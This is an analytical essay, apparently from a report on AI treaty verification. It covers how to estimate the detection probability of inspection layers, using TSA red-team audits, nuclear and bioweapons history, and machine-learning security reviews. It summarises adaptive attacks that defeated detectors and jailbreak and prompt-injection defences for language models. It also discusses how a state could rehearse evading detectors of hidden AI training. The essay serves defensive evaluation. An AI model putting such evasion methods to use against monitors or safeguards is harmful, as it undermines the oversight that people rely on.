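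Inspectors also deduced secret dimensions of weapon parts from empty shipping containers that the plants treated as unclassified. Across the exercise, they had access to 34 classified items at the lowest level of access and 112 at the highest. A government would therefore be most reluctant to give the access that made detection possible. The exercise took 43 person-years, which is one reason there will probably be few realistic trials of any inspection scheme.

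### When the exercise is easier than the real thing

Most trials will be less demanding than a real attempt by a state. An analyst can allow for this by counting each trial as a fraction of a trial. A power prior does so by raising the likelihood from the exercise to a power w between 0 and 1. With a Beta prior, the analyst adds wk detections and wm misses instead of k and m.

Suppose a layer succeeds in 20 out of 20 exercises, and the analyst counts each as a fifth of a realistic trial. The 20 successes then count as four, which moves a uniform prior to Beta(5, 1), with a mean of 0.83. At full weight, the mean would be 0.95. Discounting the exercises has a larger effect on the value that p has a 95% chance of exceeding, which falls from 87% to 55%.

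Nothing in the exercise determines the weight w. With the same 20 successes, a weight of 0.1 gives a mean of 0.75 and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.92, so showing results for the whole range is sensible. A more serious weakness is that discounting reduces the influence of the evidence without correcting its bias. If the exercise is too easy, its success rate will be too high, and with enough trials the estimate will approach that rate under any fixed discount. For example, 2,000 easy successes at a weight of 0.2 give a mean of 0.998.

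The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, has long tested its airport screeners by having people try to carry mock weapons past them. Local TSA staff ran many of these tests at their own airports. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors. This was probably because screeners could tell when a local test was under way. Officials at seven of the ten airports the auditors contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

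A later audit, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), found the same problem in a redesigned programme. At one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff hid the mock weapons in the same bag every time. The auditors compared results from local teams with those from headquarters teams, using 12,000 tests from a single year. An estimate based on 12,000 independent trials has a margin of error below one percentage point. Yet the local teams recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams did, by more than the TSA's own standard allowed. For checked baggage the two sets of results agreed within that standard, perhaps because screeners there don't meet the person who packed the bag.

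Outside testers got a very different result from far fewer trials. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers working for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got past the checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The official results are classified, but government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Three detections in 70 attempts is a detection rate of 4%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%.

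Clustering is less of a worry here than in FT-34. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as inspector general, Roth (2015) said that his staff had run the tests at eight airports of different sizes and that the results were consistent at every one, so a single bad airport or broken machine can't explain them. He attributed the failures to a combination of technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were "simply missing". Routine screening could not have shown this, because screeners can count only the weapons they find.

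The press called the testers "Red Teams", but Roth said they were auditors without any special knowledge or training, which makes the exercise easier for the screeners than a real attack by professionals. If screeners miss weapons carried by auditors, they will probably miss those carried by trained attackers too. An analyst using a power prior should therefore discount the screeners' successes in an easy exercise like this one, but give their misses close to full weight. That makes 12%, the top of the range, more like a ceiling on the detection probability, and discounting should not raise it.

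The contractor's work at the 40 airports suggests a better approach than guessing at w. An outside team can repeat some of the insiders' trials under stricter conditions, and the gap between the two sets of results directly estimates how much the easier trials overstate the layer's detection probability. For a power monitor, the outsiders would bring their own disguises and run them on chips the monitor's developers had never seen.

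The 2019 audit also describes practical ways the TSA's inspection office keeps trials independent. The office picks airports at random and gives local managers almost no notice. Its testers go through several checkpoints at the same time and leave after one round, because word of the test may spread from one checkpoint to the others. The office discards any result from a screener who has faced the same mock weapon before.

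## Why do fixed tests overstate detection of an opponent who adapts?

A fixed test, such as Kimpson's trial of five disguises, measures average detection over the evasions the tester thought of. An adaptive adversary studies the layer and uses the evasion it can find that is least likely to be detected. The detection probability for that evasion will usually be well below the average.

Suppose the detection probability varies uniformly from 0.6 to 1 across all possible evasions. A fixed test of randomly chosen evasions will give a figure of about 0.8. If a cheater finds k evasions at random and uses the best of them, the expected detection probability is

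0.6 + 0.4 / (k + 1).

This comes to 0.7 for three evasions and about 0.64 for ten. The cheater gains little by looking for more than ten, because no evasion has a detection probability below 0.6.

The gap is much wider when a few evasions are far better than the rest. Suppose a layer has a detection probability of 0.99 against 95% of possible evasions and only 0.1 against the other 5%. The average is still about 0.95. A test of five random evasions has a 77% chance of missing the weak spot and making the layer look nearly perfect. A cheater who tries 50 evasions has a 92% chance of finding the weak spot, so the expected detection probability falls to 0.17.

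AI verification layers have shown high detection rates in most test cases but much lower rates in the hardest. Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector on 20 families of evasion, leaving each family out of the training data when testing on it. The detector caught 92.2% on average and at least 93% in 15 of the families, but only 42.6% in the hardest. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the simulated detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of 46 settings, but only 45% in the worst.

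The detector's 87% success rate against the best-hidden runs over a full day is also an average, taken over runs whose training steps the simulation paced at random. Whether a run escaped depended on its pace, and a longer test would have caught almost none of the runs that escaped. An operator who knew the detector could choose a pace that favours escape.

### The record in machine-learning security

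Researchers in machine-learning security have compared fixed tests with adaptive ones for almost a decade. Their early work concerned adversarial examples, inputs (usually images) that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. Developers published many defences with impressive test results, and reviewers then attacked each one with methods designed for it.

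Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods for detecting altered images and evaded all ten. One method had caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. An attack tailored to that method succeeded every time, with only about 10% more alteration to the images.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. They defeated six completely, reducing the protected networks' accuracy to 9% or less, and a seventh partially. One of the other two held up under adaptive attack, keeping 47% accuracy, and they found nothing to contradict its developers' claims.

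By 2020 most developers were running their own adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested 13 defences, nearly all of which had been through such a test, and substantially reduced the protection each one gave. The developers of one detector had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The first attack in the re-test cut that rate to 17%, and a refined version cut it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the developers had the right tools but used them badly, for example by reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. AI verification may have the same problem, because its most thorough test so far was also run by developers on their own detector.

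The latest large review, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), re-tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden content, and others prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the review's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that had stopped up to 99% of a standard set of attacks stopped fewer than 5% of the adaptive ones.

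We can't infer from these reviews how often a treaty layer would fail. The reviewers chose which defences to re-test, and Carlini took part in all four reviews. Altering an image also takes an attacker almost no effort, whereas disguising a training run can waste a lot of computing. But the errors in the original tests nearly always overstated the protection, often by most of its reported value.

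### What a good adaptive test requires

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, calls non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility". *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language models, rates fixed attacks slightly higher, as a useful baseline. Both recommend attacks tailored to the particular defence.

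A red team needs full knowledge of the layer, including its software and alarm threshold, to design such attacks. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on one of the language-model defences succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

The red team also needs a budget that reflects what a state would spend. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of chips.

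Within that budget, the testers should be free to change methods, because a contract that specifies which evasions to try turns the exercise back into a fixed test. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 of the defences they studied. In the 2025 review, an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants in a public competition between them succeeded in all of those cases.

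It also makes sense to hire outsiders as the red team and pay them for each new evasion, because developers who break their own layer create work and embarrassment for themselves. The outsiders should be paid only if they complete the violation using no more time and resources than a state would accept. Otherwise they could get paid for hiding a training run so slow that no state would bother with it.

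Finally, the testers need a stopping rule, such as ending the test only after a set amount of work has produced no better evasion. They should fix it in advance, because it is tempting to stop when the results look good. Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds show how misleading that could be:

| Round | New evasions | Lowest detection rate, existing detector | Lowest detection rate for an unfamiliar evasion, after retraining |
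|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6% | 59% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48% | 87% |
| 4 | Combining methods, using several chips | 71% | 98% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the detector's internals | 6% | 43% |

The detector lost most of its progress in the fifth round. Both measures had risen every round until then, and a tester who stopped after the fourth could have reported a detection rate of 98% even for unfamiliar evasions.

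### Plotting detection against effort

A single detection rate doesn't show how hard the red team tried. It is more informative to plot the lowest detection probability found so far against the total effort spent, in person-weeks or money, with the false alarm rate held constant. The curve can only fall or stay level. If the developers repair the layer, the testers should start a new curve. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) does something similar for nine image defences, relating each one's performance to the strength of an adaptive attacker.

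If the detection curve is still falling when the money runs out, its last value is only an upper limit on the detection probability, because further work would probably have found a better evasion. Tramèr and colleagues' first attack on the detector with the claimed rate of 71.4% reduced that rate to 17%. If they had stopped there, they would have missed that a slightly better attack made the detector worthless.

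A level curve is more reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the layer is sound. In the lopsided example above, the curve would stay at 0.99 until the red team found the weak spot, then drop to 0.1. If a red team tries 30 independent ideas and none works, as many as one idea in ten might still work, by the same reasoning as for a run of successful trials. A cheater with ten equally good ideas could then have a 63% chance of finding one that works, and a cheater with 30 could have a 95% chance. To bring the upper limit on the cheater's chance below 10%, the red team would have to try about 28 times as many ideas as the cheater without success, which few red teams could do against a determined state.

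Chance can also make a layer look worse than it is. Suppose a red team tries ten evasions ten times each, and the true detection probability is 0.8 for all of them. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 0.59, because at least one evasion is likely to get lucky. The testers should therefore repeat the most successful evasion in fresh trials and plot that result.

### Can a treaty cheater practise?

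The attackers in these reviews could attack a defence thousands of times and lose nothing when they failed. An inspected state that cheats on a treaty may not have this advantage. It can't practise freely on the live system, because its first failure might expose the whole plan.

A cheater needs practice to find out which evasion is best. A state that has ten evasions but doesn't know how they compare can only guess which to use. In the uniform example, this raises its expected detection probability from 0.64 back to 0.8, the same as in the fixed test.

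A state might instead practise on a substitute. Carlini and Wagner's review includes an attacker who knows how the developers built a detector but has to rehearse on a home-made version. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, and they need a very close substitute. If the same held for verification, an evasion that never failed in rehearsal would still be detected more than half the time. That would be enough to deter a state that stood to lose at least as much as it could gain.

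A cheater may also have to succeed many times in a row. Reviewers count a defence as broken if 90% of attacks get through, but a state with a 90% chance of evading each of 30 independent checks would evade all of them only 4% of the time. Repeated checks help inspectors in this way only if failures occur at random, not if the state has found a flaw that works every time.

Fear of failure will stop some states from cheating, but it won't make the remaining violations easier to detect. A cautious state will cheat only after its rehearsals have gone well, so the violations that do happen will tend to be those the layer is worst at catching.

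The better the state can copy the detection system, the less of their advantage the inspectors keep. For power monitoring, the copy could be almost perfect. The state owns the same chips, the inspectors record permitted work on its premises, and anyone can buy a current probe. Kimpson has published both the recordings and the analysis code. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their detector and invited others to try to beat it. If a state's private copy matches the live system in every way that affects detection, the state can try thousands of evasions in secret and use only those that worked. It is then in the same position as the laboratory attacker, so the worst case is the right estimate.

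Inspectors can make the copy less faithful by keeping some details secret, such as the exact threshold or the sampling times. They can also store the measurements and re-examine them later with a detector that didn't exist when the state was rehearsing. Since a state might steal the secrets, the red team should test the layer both with and without them. The difference between the two results would measure how much of the detection probability depends on secrecy.

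If a state can buy or build the equipment used in a verification layer, inspectors should assume that it has already practised evading it. A state can't practise against a whistleblower programme, because although it can vet and watch its engineers, it can't test in advance whether one of them will talk. The detection probability for layers that depend on people may therefore lie somewhere between the average and the worst case.

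## What does the inspected state know that inspectors do not?

Rehearsal is one of several ways for an inspected state to learn how well a layer works before deciding whether to cheat. The state also owns the building, and its engineers, unlike the inspectors, are there every day and know which sensors have been failing and which corners the cameras miss. Harack and colleagues warn that a great power with unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines any control built into it.

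If the state's own companies make the chips, it may know of hidden features that nobody else can find. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace impurities that control how its silicon conducts electricity. The chip's layout stayed the same, and the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

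The state also hires the staff. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work, even against a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues expect them to work in open settings such as academic research, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where a state can vet its staff and threaten their families. Whoever is right, the state knows how far it has vetted or threatened its staff, and inspectors can only guess.

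Finally, the state can learn what inspectors notice from the questions they ask. For example, it can let a harmless irregularity happen and see whether anyone asks about it. Harack and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which inspectors compare a state's declared power use with their own estimates. The state could learn from the results how much the inspectors can find out without its help. It may even be able to test the alarm threshold with real violations because, as Cankaya points out, a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction.

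### What inspectors can keep to themselves

Inspectors can choose at random what to check and when. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A state that knows this formula still doesn't know which records inspectors will check. Surprise inspections similarly hide the timing of a visit from the state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

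Inspectors may also have satellite images, intercepted messages or an informant that the state doesn't know about. But according to *How to Catch a GPU*, it is unclear whether current methods would find a data centre the size of a single rack of servers.

Random timing doesn't help inspectors catch a violation that their instruments can't detect, and the state is better placed than they are to know whether it has one. Secret sources are more valuable in that case, because the state can't discover them by studying the equipment.

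### Detection when the state chooses whether to cheat

Suppose that a layer is either sound, with a detection probability of 0.9, or flawed, with a detection probability of 0.3. Inspectors can't tell which, but they think it is sound with probability 0.8. They will quote an average of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

That figure is right for a violation staged by testers who know no more than the inspectors. But a state that knows whether the layer is flawed, and cheats only if it is, faces a detection probability of 0.3. This is a selection effect, because actual violations are not a random sample of possible ones.

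The state's knowledge need not be perfect. Suppose it judges 80% of sound layers and 80% of flawed layers correctly. Out of 100 such layers, 80 are sound, and the state wrongly judges 16 of them to be flawed. The other 20 are flawed, and it correctly judges 16 of them to be flawed. It cheats when it judges a layer to be flawed, so it cheats in 32 cases, half of them against sound layers. The average detection probability in those cases is 0.6.

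| How often the state's judgement is right | Detection probability when it cheats |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a guess) | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The figure that inspectors need is therefore the chance of detection given that the state has chosen to cheat:

P(detection | cheating attempted) = 0.9 × P(sound | attempted) + 0.3 × P(flawed | attempted).

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the same point about a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds "given that it occurs" and by the damage it would do. They object that "given that it occurs" leaves out the attacker's reasons for attacking when he does. Even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probability if the attacker will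 act on information the experts don't have.

The error matters most when the average detection probability looks high enough to deter cheating. If a state would gain twice as much from cheating as it would lose if caught, deterrence requires a detection probability above two thirds. An average of 0.78 would deter a state that knew no more than the inspectors. But a state that can tell whether the layer is flawed 80% of the time will cheat whenever it thinks there is a flaw, because its chance of being caught is then only 0.6.

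A state can also wait to act until detection is less likely. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose a layer's detection probability varies from month to month, as staff leave and equipment breaks, and is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1. Its average is 0.75, but a state that can track it and waits for a month below 0.6 will face an average of 0.55 after waiting about five months.

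Past results can mislead for the same reason. In an invented example from Brown and Cox, defenders see that attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so they would strengthen their protection against A. But the attackers know that their elite members carried out most of the successful attacks and almost always used A. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. B was the better method for both groups, so pushing attackers towards it would help them succeed more often. Inspectors who rank evasion methods by how often they have caught each one could make the same mistake if the most skilled cheaters favour one method.

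Secret sources limit the selection effect, because a state can't time its violation around something it can't observe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an informant unknown to the state would report the violation, whether or not the layer is flawed. A state that knows the layer is flawed then faces a detection probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 instead of 0.3.

### Why the layers fail together

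Suppose there are two layers of this kind, with independent flaws. Inspectors would calculate a combined detection probability of 1 − 0.22² = 0.95. The state still stands to gain twice what it could lose, and it knows the condition of both layers. It complies if only one is flawed, because the combined detection probability is then 0.93, but cheats if both are flawed, because the probability falls to 0.51.

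Both layers will be flawed only 4% of the time, but the state will choose those times to cheat. The flaws will therefore coincide in every violation, even though they are independent when engineers examine the equipment. This can happen without a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables both layers.

The second layer still helps, but mainly by leaving fewer opportunities to cheat. The chance of an undetected violation is 14% (0.2 × 0.7) with one layer and about 2% with two. Much of this benefit could disappear under a long agreement. If flaws came and went independently each year, there would be a 34% chance that both layers were flawed in the same year at least once in ten years.

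Cankaya points out that an attack has to beat every layer at once, at every attempt, which is harder than beating one of them in a laboratory. That is a good reason to have several layers, but it doesn't justify multiplying their average miss rates, because a state that can rehearse against all of them will attack only when it expects to succeed.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

Much of the state's advantage comes from its control of the equipment, a problem that nuclear arms control has long faced too. Inspectors might want to measure the radiation from a warhead to confirm that it is real, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. The inspected state, or host, therefore needs to be confident that the equipment leaks no secrets (certification), while the inspectors need to be confident that its results are genuine (authentication). *Authentication Issues in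 Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), a set of slides, applies both terms to the whole system, not only the hardware.

Protecting the inspected state's secrets conflicts with letting inspectors check the measurements. An information barrier can hide the measurement and show only a simple result, such as whether the amount of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. But *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that the barrier also hides the information inspectors would use to check the result. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, since the other could tamper with it afterwards.

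Their proposed solution starts with joint design. Neither side may include a "black box", any part the other doesn't fully understand. The host then certifies several identical copies. Inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where they can test it however they like or take it apart. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

Random selection makes tampering risky. Suppose the host supplies ten copies, inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to dismantle, and dismantling always reveals tampering. The host's best strategy is to rig five copies. This gives it a 28% chance of succeeding, which requires inspectors to use a rigged copy and dismantle a clean one, and a 50% chance of being caught. If inspectors dismantle three copies instead of one, the host's best chance of success falls to 13%.

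These figures hold only if dismantling can reveal the tampering. If no laboratory could find it, the host could safely rig all ten copies. This is a serious problem for advanced chips. Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so a clean chip in the laboratory doesn't guarantee a clean one in the data centre. Random checks could still expose a scheme that requires many altered chips, but would probably miss one that requires only one.

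Inspectors also have to guard the chosen copy from selection until use, inside a building that the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues call this extremely difficult and say that the practicalities of random selection are "not well understood". In the joint test, it is hard to put a known sample into the equipment without the host knowing which one it is, so a rigged device could work properly during the test and give false results later. Their proposal also assumes that both governments are committed to the agreement, so it doesn't cover a state that has already decided to cheat.

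According to MacArthur and colleagues, joint design has been only partially demonstrated. Benz and Tolk (2018) report in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that research on certification and authentication had been going on for 30 years by 2018. Cankaya concludes that nobody in those decades managed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than very minimal chips.

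Cankaya therefore proposes that each side use its own processors instead of looking for a chip that both trust. Simple glass splitters would copy the data so that each side could check the other's results. For example, the inspectors' network tap would send out hashes of the traffic, and the host would recompute them to confirm that the tap was sending nothing else. Both sides could examine the splitters under a microscope. Engineers have yet to validate the full arrangement or let a red team attack it.

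Sensors that only the inspectors control would remove one opportunity for tampering, but the host would worry about what else they record. Cankaya proposes that the inspectors' radio and sound sensors send only an alarm, and that both sides check that the sensors work as specified. Harack and colleagues note that detailed power-meter readings can leak data under some conditions, but aggregated readings cannot. A host will therefore prefer aggregated readings, even if they make hidden training harder to detect. A meter that works correctly can still give misleading readings when the host controls what it measures, as Kimpson's corrupted reference recordings showed.

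### Does publishing a weakness help cheaters?

Publishing a weakness gives a state some of the knowledge that the selection effect depends on. In the single-layer example, a state whose judgement was right 80% of the time faced a detection probability of 0.6. If researchers publish the flaw and nobody repairs it, the state no longer has to guess and the probability falls to 0.3. If inspectors repair it first, the probability rises to 0.9.

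Whether publishing a weakness helps inspectors or cheaters more depends on whether the state already knew about it and how quickly inspectors can repair it. For a power monitor, publication probably helps inspectors more, because a state can buy the same probe and find the weakness itself, and the developers can retrain their software. Cankaya and colleagues note that flaws in a chip's manufacture can't be patched once the chips are in use, so publishing one could help cheaters for as long as those chips stay in service.

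Openness can also prevent cheating by showing a state that a layer is sound. Suppose the gain from cheating is four times the loss, so a state is deterred only if the detection probability is above 0.8. A state that knows only the average detection probability, 0.78, will always cheat and will escape detection 22% of the time. A state that knows the truth will cheat only if the layer is flawed, which reduces the chance of an undetected violation to 14%. Brown and Cox find a similar effect in an example with two possible attacks. An attacker who can't research either attack in advance always tries one, while an attacker who can learn whether each would work attacks only 72% of the time.

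Harack and colleagues favour designing verification systems in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Under a reciprocal agreement, each government is both inspector and inspected, so a government that discovers a flaw in shared equipment may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. A public reward would make that riskier, because someone else might report the flaw first.

Inspectors can be open about the design without disclosing every test. Harack and colleagues would keep some test content secret, since a state that knows the questions can prepare a model to pass them. Inspection times and informants' names should also stay secret, because publishing them would help a cheater without helping anyone repair the layer. If inspectors find a flaw they can't repair, it may also be better to keep it secret and add another layer on the same route. Until that layer is in place, they should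 use the lower detection probability, because the state may have found the flaw too.

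## What do years of clean monitoring reports show?

When a monitoring period ends with no violation found (a clean report), either the state complied or the inspectors missed a violation. An agreement can therefore run for ten years without a recorded violation even if it is poorly monitored.

### Ten clean years

Suppose the inspected state cheats in a fraction c of years, and a layer detects each violation with probability p. Ignoring false alarms, inspectors find a violation only if the state cheats and the layer catches it, which has probability cp. The chance of a clean year is 1 − cp, and if the years are independent, the chance of n clean years in a row is

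(1 − cp)ⁿ.

Suppose the state cheats in 2% of years, and the layer's chance of detecting cheating in such a year is either 0.9 (strong) or 0.3 (weak). The probability of ten clean years is 0.83 with a strong layer and 0.94 with a weak one. An analyst who started with even odds would now assign a probability of 0.47 to the layer being strong and 0.53 to it being weak. The clean record is slight evidence that the layer is weak, because a strong layer would have been more likely to catch something. The shift is small because the state probably didn't cheat in those ten years. It would take about 90 clean years to reach odds of three to one that the layer is weak.

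A clean record is better evidence about compliance than about the detection probability, p. If the cheating rate is 2% a year, the chance of at least one violation in ten years is 18% before anyone looks at the reports. After ten clean reports, that chance falls to 2% if the layer is strong but only to 13% if it is weak. For an analyst who doesn't know which it is, the chance is about 8%. Clean reports therefore justify some confidence in compliance, but how much depends on p, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

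Even that confidence may be too high if violations last for years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has run one hidden programme throughout the decade. If the layer has an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, ten clean years reduce the 20% to below 1%. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the layer can detect this kind of programme at all, and that if it can, it finds the programme in the first year. Ten clean years then reduce the 20% only to 15%, the same as one clean year would.

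### Deterrence and undemanding treaties

The calculation so far assumes that the state cheats equally often under both layers. In practice, a state that expects to be caught will cheat less, as the deterrence threshold implies. If the strong layer cuts cheating to a third of its former rate, cp is 0.006 for both layers, and a clean record of any length cannot distinguish them. If it cuts cheating to 0.1% of years, ten clean years raise the probability that the layer is strong, but only from 0.50 to 0.51.

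Clean reports cannot separate how often a state cheats (c) from how likely monitoring is to detect it (p), because the likelihood of a clean record depends only on the product cp. Ten clean years give a 95% upper bound of 26% on cp, by the same calculation as for a run of successful trials. The state could then be cheating in as many as 29% of years if p is 0.9, or 86% if p is 0.3.

The cheating rate may also be low for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance often comes from treaties that ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. If the United States and China capped training runs far above anything either had planned, both would have clean records even without monitoring. Those records would be poor evidence about later years, when one of them might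 badly want to exceed the cap.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of nuclear material, yet Iraq had circumvented the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, writes that the secret weapons programme went undetected for a decade.

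IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the declared facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Much of the secret work took place elsewhere at the centre. However likely the inspectors were to detect diversion from the declared facilities, their probability of detecting work in the undeclared ones was close to zero, and more visits to the declared facilities would not have raised it. Clean reports from declared data centres would be equally poor evidence about hidden ones.

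After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights of access, but the first team found stripped and deliberately wrecked buildings and no proof. One clue was an electrical load at a site called Tarmiya that didn't fit the transformer factory Iraq had declared. Reconnaissance photographs provided the decisive evidence, showing Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. The next team chased the equipment and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles leaving a military camp by the back exit. In July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported, as Thorne recounts.

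In March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. This time the clean report was right, and the American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict it. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, credits the agency's methods, which included unannounced inspections and large databases built during the 1990s. Those methods are good reasons to trust the 2003 report more than the earlier ones. But there was no programme to detect, so the correct answer is not itself evidence of a high detection probability. It is better evidence of a low false alarm rate, since the inspectors worked under intense pressure and still didn't report a programme.

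### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain had proposed on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union left it out of the final text. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, and they were violating the convention from 1975, when it took effect. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

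Other governments had to rely on intelligence, which did produce a warning. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a "high probability" that the laboratory still had an active weapons programme. The US State Department dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

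The dispute lasted more than a decade. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reviewed the evidence for the CIA and doubted the agency's conclusion. As late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, when autopsy slides and wind records pointed to a leak from the military compound. By then President Yeltsin had admitted the violation. The American accusations had understated the Soviet programme.

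Detection therefore took five years if an intelligence committee's judgement counts, or seventeen if it requires an admission. A separate false alarm may have contributed to the delay. In the 1980s the United States also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain". That charge proved unsubstantiated, and Wampler and Blanton think this probably reinforced Meselson's doubts about the anthrax.

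The case also tests the hope that large projects involve too many people to stay secret. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts how Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed the programme's enormous scope. That was 14.6 years after the convention took effect. If the chance of such a defection was the same every year, the obvious estimate is about 7% a year, but a single case is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 22%. Even after the defection, Soviet leaders went on denying the programme, and British and American experts who visited its facilities in January 1991 came away more suspicious but without an admission.

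### What "known" failures leave out

Nuclear arms control as a whole has a better record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three families of agreements: those to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to limit American and Russian arsenals, and to ban nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failures. Each of these systems has faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and detected all of them.

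The older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and failed in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all built secret facilities while under them. Since the late 1990s, many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. But Baker calls these stronger safeguards "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. The main exception is Iran, where inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear activity. In 2021, 132 states had both the older safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. For 60 of them, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there were undeclared activities that year.

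A failure can enter this record only if somebody later reveals it. Suppose that every detected violation becomes known, but only a fraction d of the missed ones do. The detection rate among known violations is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If the true detection probability is 0.5 and one in ten missed violations is later discovered, the system will appear to detect 91% of violations. If three violations are known, there is a 75% chance that the system detected all of them. If no missed violation is ever discovered, the apparent detection rate is 100% regardless of the true rate.

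Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. States that want weapons for deterrence or prestige usually have to let others know about them, and new leaders sometimes expose old programmes, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil and Libya. Both arguments are reasonable, though Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons. They are weaker for AI because a state could use a secretly trained model for research or espionage for years without telling anyone, so d might be much lower. Disclosure also takes time, so the newer systems' records look better than they should, since some failures may not have surfaced yet.

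### Smuggled AI chips

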